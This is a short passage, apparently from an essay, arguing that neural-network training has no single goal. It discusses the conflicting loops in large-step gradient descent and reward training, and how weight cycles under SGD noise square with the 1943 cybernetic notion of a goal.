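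The remaining answer is that training has no single goal. Large-step gradient descent contains one loop that reduces the error and another that limits the sharpness, and reward training adds a penalty that pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself. These loops can conflict. With η at 0.1, the two-weight network cannot settle at zero error, because every zero-error solution is sharper than the limit of 20. Asking which loop has the real goal may be a mistake, like asking whether the hunger neurons are for eating or for saving heat when they do both.

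With uneven noise, the weights in SGD may move in loops, which smooth descent on one fixed function can't produce. Such loops rule out describing the weights as always moving downhill on some fixed function. They don't rule out a goal in the 1943 sense, which requires a final condition and a correction but no function to minimise. Even when the weights move in loops, the gradient still brings them back towards the centre after each random kick.
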